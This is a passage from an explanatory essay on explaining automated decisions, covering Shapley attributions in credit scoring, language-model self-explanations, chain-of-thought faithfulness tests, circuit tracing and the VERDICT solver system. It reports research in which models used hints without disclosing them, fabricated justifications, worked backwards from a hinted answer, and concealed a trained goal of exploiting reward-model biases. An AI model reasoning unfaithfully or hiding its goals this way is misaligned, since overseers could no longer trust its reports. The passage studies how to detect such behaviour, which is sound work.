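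Another model might score an applicant 0.80 using his debts, his missed payments and a credit agency's flag for missed payments. The flag duplicates the missed payments, so either one has the same effect as both. A sufficiency test keeps only the field that the explanation names and sets the others to reference values. Missed payments alone give 0.60 and debts alone give 0.40, so missed payments are the better explanation by this test. A comprehensiveness test resets only the named field. Resetting the missed payments leaves the score at 0.80 because the flag is still there. Resetting the debts lowers it to 0.60, so debts are the better explanation by this second test.

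Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is not enough until someone specifies what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim. They applied this to a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices by their average Shapley value. The purpose and form of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices, but others remained open. Specifying the claim and the comparisons is a better response to disagreement than looking for the one correct method, because it forces the bank to say what question it is answering.

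### What happens if a field changes

People often read an attribution as advice. Shapley values with the first reference group give debts the largest share, so the man pays off €10,000 and applies again. He now owes €30,000 and still scores 0.80, because the score doesn't start to fall until debts drop below €20,000. The attribution accurately divided the gap between his score and the reference applicant's, but it didn't show how the score changes between those two points.

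*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. First, the shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average reference score. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, each field's share must depend only on that field's own effect.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether a small change in debts would affect the score. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly detecting an effect, and specificity the chance of correctly reporting none, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. For any such rule,

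sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss reaches 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof works because a field can get the same share in two models that behave differently near the applicant, as long as differences further away offset the ones nearby.

This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also holds only if the model could have taken many shapes. A bank can rule out some of the problematic shapes by building its model so that more debt never improves an applicant's score. The man would then know that paying off debt can't lower his score, but not whether it would raise it.

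To test whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. They varied the value of one field at a time and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect on the output. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based only on the area around one record, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but in many other cases they did no better than guessing. Because all the models were neural networks, the results may not carry over to the decision-tree models that Sudjianto and Burakov studied.

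*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that giving each field a separate share of the score can fail even in much simpler models, if just one group of fields is correlated. It also shows that giving one share to the whole group can work in such cases, which is another reason to treat balance, limit and credit use as a group.

A bank can find out how changing a data field would affect a score by making the change and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten fields with no false alarms and catch over 90% of the real effects, if there is a known limit on how sharply the score can change. Those runs take little computing for most scoring models. These findings are a strong objection to using Shapley values as advice, but a weaker objection to using them in an adverse action notice, which has to state what the lender scored but not what the applicant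 should do next.

### When the bank chooses the explanation

A developer looking for errors in a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused an applicant would rather he didn't challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail in the bank's case because the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and even the model. Each choice may be defensible, so an outsider can't show that the resulting explanation is wrong. In one of their examples, two models that agreed on 94% of predictions got different explanations for a person for whom they made the same prediction.

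Developers can also build a model that discriminates by race or gender but looks harmless when explained with LIME or SHAP, as Slack and colleagues showed on three datasets, including German Credit. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such manipulation, but an examiner can also test for discrimination without an explanation method, by submitting realistic pairs of applications that differ only in gender and comparing the decisions.

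Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner must be able to run the model to check an explanation, and that an examiner who can run the model should test it directly and ignore the explanation. This is persuasive for a regulator, but it offers little to a loan applicant, who can't run the model and may have nothing except what the bank tells him. He is better off if the bank must follow rules that limit its choices.

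The most useful of these rules is to fix the reference group before making any decisions and use it for everyone. The bank could still choose a group that suits it overall, but it couldn't pick the most convenient reason for each applicant. The simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov supports this rule. They compared attributions from their trained model with attributions from the true risk formula that generated the data. With the reference group fixed, both sets of attributions gave the same main reason for 93.2% of refused applicants. This weakens the claim that small differences between models make explanations arbitrary. However, their trained model was almost as accurate as the true formula, which a real bank can't count on.

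The bank should also test how stable its explanations are. It can take a sample of refusals, recompute the explanations with new random samples, tiny changes to the record and another defensible reference group, and count how often the main reason changes. If the main reason often switches between two candidates, the bank should tell the applicant both. An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, since a method that gave every applicant the same reason would also pass.

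Even Bordt and colleagues accept that these methods are useful for debugging. Suppose a developer notices that time at the current address is listed as the main factor in thousands of refusals, and discovers that the software stored blank answers as zero months. If the lead had been false, the developer could have found out by running a few records through the model, and nobody would have been refused a loan because of it.

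### Where each field came from

An attribution doesn't show whether the record is correct. Suppose three of the man's four missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. The 0.25 share for missed payments still correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it doesn't reveal the error. With the correct count of one missed payment, he would score 0.40 and get the loan.

To find such an error, the bank needs to record the provenance of every field: who supplied the value and when, which account or document it refers to, and how the bank's software processed it before scoring. The processing record is important for calculated fields. A customer with a balance of €4,000 and a limit of €8,000 is using 50% of their credit. If the bank's data wrongly lists the limit as €5,000, the figure becomes 80%, and an attribution to high credit use won't show that the limit is wrong.

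Missing information needs a separate record. Sudjianto and Burakov also used real credit data in which special values are coded as −7 and −8, and their models treated these codes as ordinary numbers. A lender that does the same could tell an applicant that a low value counted against them when the field contained only a code.

The bank can use attributions to decide which fields to check first, but it shouldn't check only the fields with the largest attributions. For an applicant who scores 0.51, an error that adds 0.02 is enough to cause the refusal. After correcting a field, the bank should rerun the version of the model that made the original decision, so that later updates don't affect the comparison.

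Accurate fields can still leave out important facts. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model that has a patient's age but not his smoking habit. An explanation might then point to his age even if smoking caused the disease. Similarly, the man's one real missed payment may have happened because his employer paid him late. No field records that, so the bank will only learn of it if he can tell someone there.

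## Explaining how a language model reached its answer

The language model in the benefit case takes a letter, a report and some rules as input, and any word in them can affect its recommendation, so there is no fixed list of fields to divide a score among. An agency that wants to know how the model came to recommend refusal can ask it for an explanation afterwards, read its chain of thought (the text it generated before its answer), or measure the activity inside the model as it ran.

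For most refusals the reviewing official doesn't need any of these, because the file shows whether the refusal is justified. An account of the model's reasoning is worth obtaining when it reveals something the file can't, most seriously that the model relied on something improper. Suppose the file also records the claimant's nationality, which has nothing to do with how far she can walk. If her nationality tipped the recommendation towards refusal, the system could still cite the January letter.

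### Asking the model

Suppose an official asks a model why it recommended refusing a claim, and it replies that the claimant can walk to the shop. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that this reply is just another output, which the model generates by predicting one word after another, as it did for the recommendation. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, the model's internal settings or its activity when it made the recommendation. If the model can't consult that information, its reply can't reflect it. Asking for the recommendation and the explanation in a single prompt may change the wording of both, but it doesn't give the model any more access to that information.

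Sarkar calls these replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. He gives the example of the New York lawyers who cited invented cases in a 2023 court filing. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real.

Sarkar is right that nothing in this procedure checks the reply against what happened. But some information about a model's internal state can get into what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found this in experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and the researchers can find patterns in it that correspond to single words. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was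 strong. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

In another experiment, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal activity, and asked what it detected. While the model read the question, they added the pattern of activity for a word such as "lightning". The model named the planted word in most trials, although the word appeared nowhere in the text.

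This is real but limited evidence of self-report. When the researchers planted nothing and started the answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The pattern for "elephant" was active, so the answer did reflect something internal, but the researchers hadn't planted it. Naming one strong word is also much easier than describing how two documents and a rule combined to produce a refusal. Sarkar mentions a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which models' own accounts of which inputs mattered performed about as well as LIME, but LIME is a weak standard because its results depend so much on its settings.

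The official can test a self-explanation if it makes a prediction. She could ask the model whether it would still have recommended refusal without the January letter, then remove the letter and rerun the case. If such predictions were usually correct on past files, the agency could use them to decide which tests to run first. The predictions couldn't replace the tests, and an official who has already rerun the case no longer needs the prediction.

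Sarkar sees a different use for this kind of text. He proposes that a system asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, and then offer arguments for and against its output. If the search had returned the June report, the model might mention it when asked for the best argument against refusal. The official could then open the report and see that it settles the claim, which is useful even if the argument has no connection with how the model reached its recommendation. Sarkar also counts references as true explanations if a reader can follow them, because they depend on a mechanism outside the model. That is too generous, since a model can cite a document it didn't rely on.

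### The text written before the answer

Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads its earlier words as it continues. It may contain what the official wants to know. If it includes the sentence "The physiotherapist measured 30 metres, but the doctor knows the patient better", the search worked but the model weighed the evidence badly. However, the chain may leave out something that mattered, or the model may have settled on the answer before writing any of it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Esakkiraja and colleagues that found models settling on answers in this way.

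Researchers can't simply compare a chain of thought with the true computation, which they don't know. The hint test gets around this by adding an influence that they do know about:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model used the hint, for example by changing its answer to match.
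4. They count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

The result is a simple rate:

faithfulness = chains that mention the hint / answers that used the hint

In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and others put the answer in what looked like metadata. On average, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. One group of hints was more troubling because the prompt included the answer with a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned these hints in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%.

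The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an official shouldn't assume that a long, detailed account is complete. The chains of thought also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

Training made only a limited difference. Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting that a model that needed its chain of thought more would put more of its real reasoning there. The rate at which Claude acknowledged using hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often made up a justification instead.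 This experiment matters for any agency that trains a model to match its officials' past decisions, because that training also rewards the result regardless of the reasons behind it.

Anthropic points out that the tests were contrived and that the quiz questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down the information it uses. That is plausible for the walking distance, which the model has to find, compare with another document and test against a rule. It is less plausible for nationality, which can make refusal more likely without the model working anything out in writing.

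Newer tests give higher figures, but they vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that Young (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. An earlier comparison summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026) also found three reasoning models, including R1, much more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but it used only one kind of hint, which invites the model to agree with the user.

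These figures don't establish that models have improved since 2025, because the models differ and the tests may too. Findings on the effect of training also conflict. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy, whereas Anthropic's training raised faithfulness for a while. An agency can't apply a rate from any of these studies to its own system and has to measure that system itself.

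Two other tests would suit the agency's files better, because neither requires a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. The agency could ask "Can she walk more than 50 metres?" in one run and "Is 50 metres or less the furthest she can walk?" in another. If the model answers yes to both, at least one chain of thought is justifying an answer that the evidence didn't determine. The study found that models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

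The other test is to damage the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have cut chains short, reworded them and inserted mistakes. In one experiment, from *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, corrupting a step had no effect on the answer after a point 70–85% of the way through the chain. If the agency's model behaves the same way, an official who reads only the last few lines will see the part that least influenced the recommendation.

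*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what matters. A chain of thought can look faithful in what it includes and still be hard to monitor because it omits a key factor. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

If a chain of thought mentions an improper factor, an official has good reason to stop and investigate, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the factor had no effect. Suppose nationality affects 100 of 1,000 recommendations, and the chain of thought discloses this in a quarter of those cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints. If no other chain mentions nationality, the official finds 25 of the affected cases. The other 75 are among the 975 chains that don't mention it, so reading one of those chains lowers the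 risk that nationality affected the recommendation only from 10% to 7.7%.

### Tracing the computation

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for producing the third kind of account, which doesn't rely on anything the model writes about itself. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led from the words of a prompt to one word of the output.

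A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information from one word to another, and a second component, called an MLP, which transforms the information at each word. The individual units of an MLP are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore begin by building a substitute that people can read:

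1. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLPs using millions of "features", only a few of which are active at any one time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They run the prompt they want to explain. They hold attention fixed as it was in the original model and add a correction wherever the substitute's output is wrong. On this prompt, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original.
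3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They discard the features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and reduces the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. They examine the remaining features, label them and group those that play the same role.
6. They suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

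The training in step 1 minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + sparsity penalty

where y(ℓ) is the output of the original MLP at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the substitute's version. The penalty grows as more features become active, which keeps the graph small enough to read. In step 3, the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. If s has an activity of 2 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, s contributes 1. All the contributions to a feature, including those from the corrections, add up to its total input. This simple addition is possible only because the researchers hold attention fixed.

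Ameisen and colleagues' clearest example is the sum 36 + 59. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features estimated the size of the answer while others computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column but kept the tens digit at 9. The same pattern would predict 92 when the features for a number ending in 9 were suppressed, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

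Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it. The stated method justifies the answer, since anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. An explanation of the benefit refusal could also fail to describe how the model reached its answer, even if every statement in it were true.

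In another Anthropic example, closer to the benefit case, researchers gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it, while its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the written ones. If a graph could make this distinction for a benefit claim, the official could see whether the model had weighed the January letter or had started from refusal and looked for support.

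### Reading words from the internal state

Gurnee and colleagues published a different method in July 2026. Their Jacobian lens doesn't trace a path to the answer. It lists the words that the model's internal state is disposed to make it produce, now or later, whether or not it ever writes them. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the internal state affects the model's final layer:

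J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the internal state at layer ℓ and word t, and t′ is the same word or any later one. The average covers the words in 1,000 prompts so that it reflects a state's general effect, not its effect in a single text. Multiplying a new internal state by J(ℓ) and converting the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary gives a ranked list of words.

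For example, the researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden intermediate step, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

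The part of the internal state that the lens captures accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the small share of brain activity that people can describe and control, unlike the activity that keeps them breathing. This part affects some tasks far more than its size suggests, so the 10% doesn't measure how much behaviour the lens explains. In the experiment where the model names an item from a category, replacing the captured part of a concept moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the much larger remainder did so in 5%.

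### Coverage and cost

No single percentage describes how much of a model's behaviour these methods explain. Ameisen and colleagues tested their substitute without corrections on an 18-layer model, using prompts where the model predicted the next word correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The substitute's first choice matched the model's in 50% of cases. The corrections in step 2 close this gap, but they appear in the graph as contributions of unknown origin. In one example, an obfuscated request for malware, corrections made up nearly all of the part of the graph that covered the scrambled words, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

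A missing feature is therefore hard to interpret. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examines a well-known result about how Claude writes rhyming couplets, notes that the original researchers found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the poems they checked. In the other poems, either the model hadn't planned a rhyme or the method missed the plan.

Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph also can't show why the model attended to one piece of text rather than another. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature that responds to the text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Researchers found separate features that seem to mark correct answers only after investigating further by hand. Choosing between a letter and a report probably depends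 on attention in a similar way, so the graph may be least informative about the step that matters most to the official.

The method also takes too much work for routine use. Training the substitute requires a lot of computation, although the developer can reuse it for any number of prompts. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 1,000 refusals would occupy a specialist for well over a year, and a real benefit file is much longer than those prompts. The lens takes less work to apply, because the researchers compute J(ℓ) once per layer and can then use it on any prompt, but someone still has to decide what the listed words mean.

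Both methods need access to the model's internals. The public tool *circuit-tracer* can produce attribution graphs only for models that already have a trained substitute. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have used Neuronpedia to publish replications and extensions, so the method is no longer used only at Anthropic. But an agency that rents a commercial model would normally depend on the supplier to run either method.

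Anthropic's 2025 examples of attribution graphs cover translation, poetry, arithmetic, factual questions and attempts to get bomb-making instructions out of the model. None involves a decision about a person's benefit, loan or treatment. An agency that used an attribution graph to defend refusing an application would be applying the method to a much longer and messier input than the prompts in those examples.

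### Looking for the influence of nationality

Internal measurements can sometimes reveal an influence that a model's own explanation omits. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the programs that scored its answers. When the model was asked about this goal, its answers tended not to reveal it, but the researchers found internal features related to it. Gurnee and colleagues found the words "reward" and "bias" in the internal state of a model with similar training. In both cases the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the fault themselves. An auditor examining a benefit system wouldn't know whether there was a fault to find.

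Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that an auditor could not settle the question by checking the lens for words such as "foreign" or the name of a country, whether or not those words appeared. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and other languages and gave it several tasks. For the Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when they asked which language the passage was in, and changed it from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when they asked for a famous author in that language. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish after the replacement, so the word in the lens did not determine which language it wrote in.

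A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But numbers appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked a question that required the count. If nationality affects a recommendation in the same automatic way, it could also fail to appear in the lens.

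The agency can check whether nationality made a difference with the same paired test that reveals discrimination by a scoring model, running the file alongside a copy that differs only in nationality. Because this model reads documents, the claimant's name, her place of birth and a note that she needed an interpreter can all suggest where she is from. The copy has to change these details consistently and leave the medical evidence alone. The agency should also rerun the whole system, including the search, because the name in a query could affect which documents come back.

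As with any edited file, one run of each version isn't enough. Suppose the system recommends refusal in 14 of 20 runs with the claimant's real nationality and in 6 of 20 with the other one. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 40 such comparisons. The gap is therefore a strong reason to set the recommendation aside and test other files. It doesn't quite prove that nationality was the cause, because a changed name can also suggest a different age or social class. The agency can check this by trying several names for each nationality.

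A comparison like this is better evidence of an improper influence than anything the model writes about itself, and it takes far less work than an attribution graph. But it only detects influences that someone has thought to test. An agency that varies nationality, sex and age will not discover that its system recommends refusal more often when a letter comes from a particular clinic or contains spelling mistakes. The other accounts are most useful for finding new influences to test. If an official notices a remark about the claimant's English in a chain of thought, or an auditor sees the word "interpreter" near the top of the lens output in hundreds of refusals, the agency knows what to change in the next copy of the file.

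## Deriving the decision from cited facts and written rules

All the explanation methods so far are attempts to work out, after the fact, what produced an output. An organisation can avoid the need for this by using a system whose stated reasons produce the decision. For a score, that means using an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. For a decision based on documents, it means writing the rule in a form that a computer can apply and using a language model only to find the facts.

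### Interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for interpretable models. Rudin points out that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, the organisation could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for only 90% of people is wrong for the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which group they are in. This is a strong objection to methods such as LIME, but a weaker one to counterfactual explanations, which the organisation can check by rerunning the model.

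Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict re-arrest just as accurately, and a defendant could check them in a minute.

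Rudin argues that a simpler model need not make more mistakes, despite the common assumption that it must, when the data consist of meaningful fields such as income or age. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

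Newer results mostly support her. *XNNTab* (2025) compares two simple methods, logistic regression and decision trees, with XGBoost, a strong but opaque method. On five of seven datasets, the better simple method came within 0.05 of XGBoost on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower, gaps too large to ignore in decisions about someone's health or income.

Some newer models narrow the gap but are harder to follow. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes models that base each prediction on past cases and show how much weight each case received. Across 55 datasets, they came within 0.12 percentage points of an opaque model built on the same neural network. That network still determines which past cases count as similar, so an applicant could see which borrowers the model compared him with but not why those borrowers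 counted as similar.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no opaque models, so it can't settle whether interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which method would do best. A bank that gets poor results from one interpretable method should therefore try several more before giving up on them.

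In the loan case, using a simpler model could change the decision. Compared with the first reference applicant, who scores 0.20, the man's debts alone add 0.20 and his missed payments alone add 0.10. A model that adds up separate effects would score him 0.50, and he would get the loan. The bank's model scores him 0.80 because it treats the two problems as much worse in combination. The bank can check past loans to see whether the combination really is much worse. If it is, the bank can add one term for it to the simpler model, which a person could still read.

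*No silver bullet* points out that interpretability also has no agreed definition, and argues that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining. A decision tree is easy to follow with six branches but not with 600. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that many real problems are too complex for interpretable models. A bank should still start with an interpretable model and require evidence from its own data before replacing it with an opaque one.

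None of this helps the benefits agency directly, because its evidence consists of letters and reports. As Leonelli (2026) writes in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." But the agency can limit what the language model does.

### How VERDICT reaches a decision

VERDICT, a system described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses language models to read documents but not to make the decision. It checks whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial, in five steps:

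1. A language model splits the trial's criteria into the smallest conditions that someone could check. Each condition has a type, such as a diagnosis or a lab value, and a link to its source text. The model also records how the conditions combine through "and", "or" and "not".
2. A language model looks for each condition in the patient's record. If the record settles the condition, VERDICT marks it as observed and stores the evidence. If the record is silent but a written policy supplies a default value, VERDICT marks it as imputed and records how the policy applied. Otherwise the condition is unresolved.
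3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, combines the criteria with the observed and imputed values. If they can all be true, the patient is eligible.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision. These are the pivotal conditions.
5. A language model describes the result in ordinary prose, without changing it.

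If φ stands for the trial's criteria and S for the patient's observed and imputed values, the rule in step 3 is

eligible if and only if φ ∧ S can be satisfied

where ∧ means "and". For an ineligible patient, step 4 keeps φ fixed and gives up as few of the values in S as possible until the criteria can be satisfied. It counts every change equally, so a different age and a repeated blood test both count as one. When several sets are equally small, the solver reports just one of them.

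One example shows why it helps to tie reasons to conditions. A language model that made the decision directly rejected a 10-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea because of his age, although the trial set no age limit. VERDICT found him eligible. VERDICT could have rejected him for his age only if its first step had wrongly added an age limit to the criteria, and a reader could have found that error there.

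The solver may give unresolved conditions whatever values make the patient eligible, and VERDICT lists these values as assumptions. VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lungs when the only inclusion criterion his record confirmed was his age. It listed 12 items to check in person, including whether a scan had confirmed the clot. Making these assumptions is reasonable for a trial because staff will examine him before enrollment. A benefits agency that copied the rule could recommend payment on almost no evidence. Its system should return "undecided" whenever the outcome depends on an unresolved condition.

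### Accuracy, consistency and preference

The researchers compared VERDICT with systems that ask a language model for the decision. They used 552 patient–trial pairs derived from the 2016 SIGIR benchmark and 363 from the 2021 TREC benchmark. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a system accepts ineligible patients or misses eligible ones.

| Benchmark | Language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
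|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR, 552 pairs | GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
| TREC, 363 pairs | GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC, 363 pairs | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC, 363 pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT had the highest score in every row, but its lead with GPT-4.1 is too small to mean much. A solver alone isn't enough for a high score, since another solver-based system scored only 0.47 to 0.70 on the TREC pairs. The SIGIR labels are imperfect because five GPT-5 judges produced them. A clinician who checked 32 pairs, deliberately chosen to include many contested ones, first disagreed with 15 of the labels, but on review most of those cases could be read either way. The TREC labels are better evidence because they come from people.

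VERDICT's advantage in consistency is clearer. The researchers wrote a policy for handling missing information and checked whether each system's decisions followed it. Systems without a solver had the policy in their instructions but reached the required decision in only 65% to 68% of cases. When the researchers applied the policy to each condition separately, the figure rose to between 71% and 81%. VERDICT follows the policy every time if the earlier steps produce the right conditions and default values.

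The clinician also compared VERDICT's explanations with those of two other systems, without knowing which system had written each one. Against the first, the clinician preferred VERDICT's explanation in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. Against the second, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 cases, called two ties and preferred the other system's in three. But in eight of these 32 comparisons, only the other system's decision matched the reference label, and the clinician still preferred VERDICT's explanation in five of those eight. If the labels are right, a clear derivation can make a wrong decision look convincing.

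### What the guarantee covers

If a system correctly identifies its pivotal conditions, changing them should reverse its decision. The researchers turn this into a measure:

pivotal flip rate = decisions that reverse / valid cases with the pivotal conditions changed

Once the criteria and the record are in formal notation, VERDICT's rate is guaranteed to be 100%, because the solver chooses the pivotal conditions by finding changes that reverse the decision. A language model still translates the text into that notation, and the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

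To test the whole system, the researchers had one language model edit the patient's record to remove the stated reasons for rejection. A second model checked the edit, and VERDICT then read the new record from scratch. It reversed its decision in 327 of 388 cases, or 84.3%. The best system without a solver reversed its decision in 65.0% of cases, and the worst in 26.6%. Asking one of the systems without a solver to list the changes that would make the patient eligible raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

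These figures make the comparison look more certain than it is. The clinician reviewed 15 of the edits made for VERDICT and accepted only seven. After adjusting for such errors, the researchers estimate VERDICT's rate at 80.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 95%. The best competitor's adjusted rate is 72.7%, well inside that interval. The researchers also tested only rejections, so nobody yet knows how often VERDICT would withdraw an approval when it should.

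The researchers also audited the translation of 348 criteria from 40 trials and found 94.3% fully correct, although the auditor was another language model applying a lenient standard. Some translations mishandled a "not", and in at least four trials a numerical range lost one of its limits, as when "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18". The solver would then prove that a 70-year-old meets the age requirement, and its logic would be valid even though the original criterion excludes that person.

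Translation errors changed 10 of the 363 TREC decisions. Missing information accounted for 31 of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official label. The researchers describe the policy for missing information as a value judgment. If the policy counts missing information as failing a requirement, it excludes people with sparse medical records, who may have the least continuous care. The patient records in both tests were invented, and they were short and free of contradictions, unlike many benefit files.

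### Two related proposals

Computational argumentation represents a case as a set of arguments that attack or support each other, and uses fixed rules to work out which ones to accept. In the benefit case, the physiotherapist's measurement would attack the argument "she walks to the shop, so she can walk more than 50 metres". Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, give the example of a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could object to that definition, and the lender could add an exception. Letting people challenge the rules goes beyond VERDICT, which takes its rules as given. But theirs is a position paper with no experiment. Leofante and colleagues cite working methods for several of the parts and say that combining them into a complete system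 will take considerable engineering.

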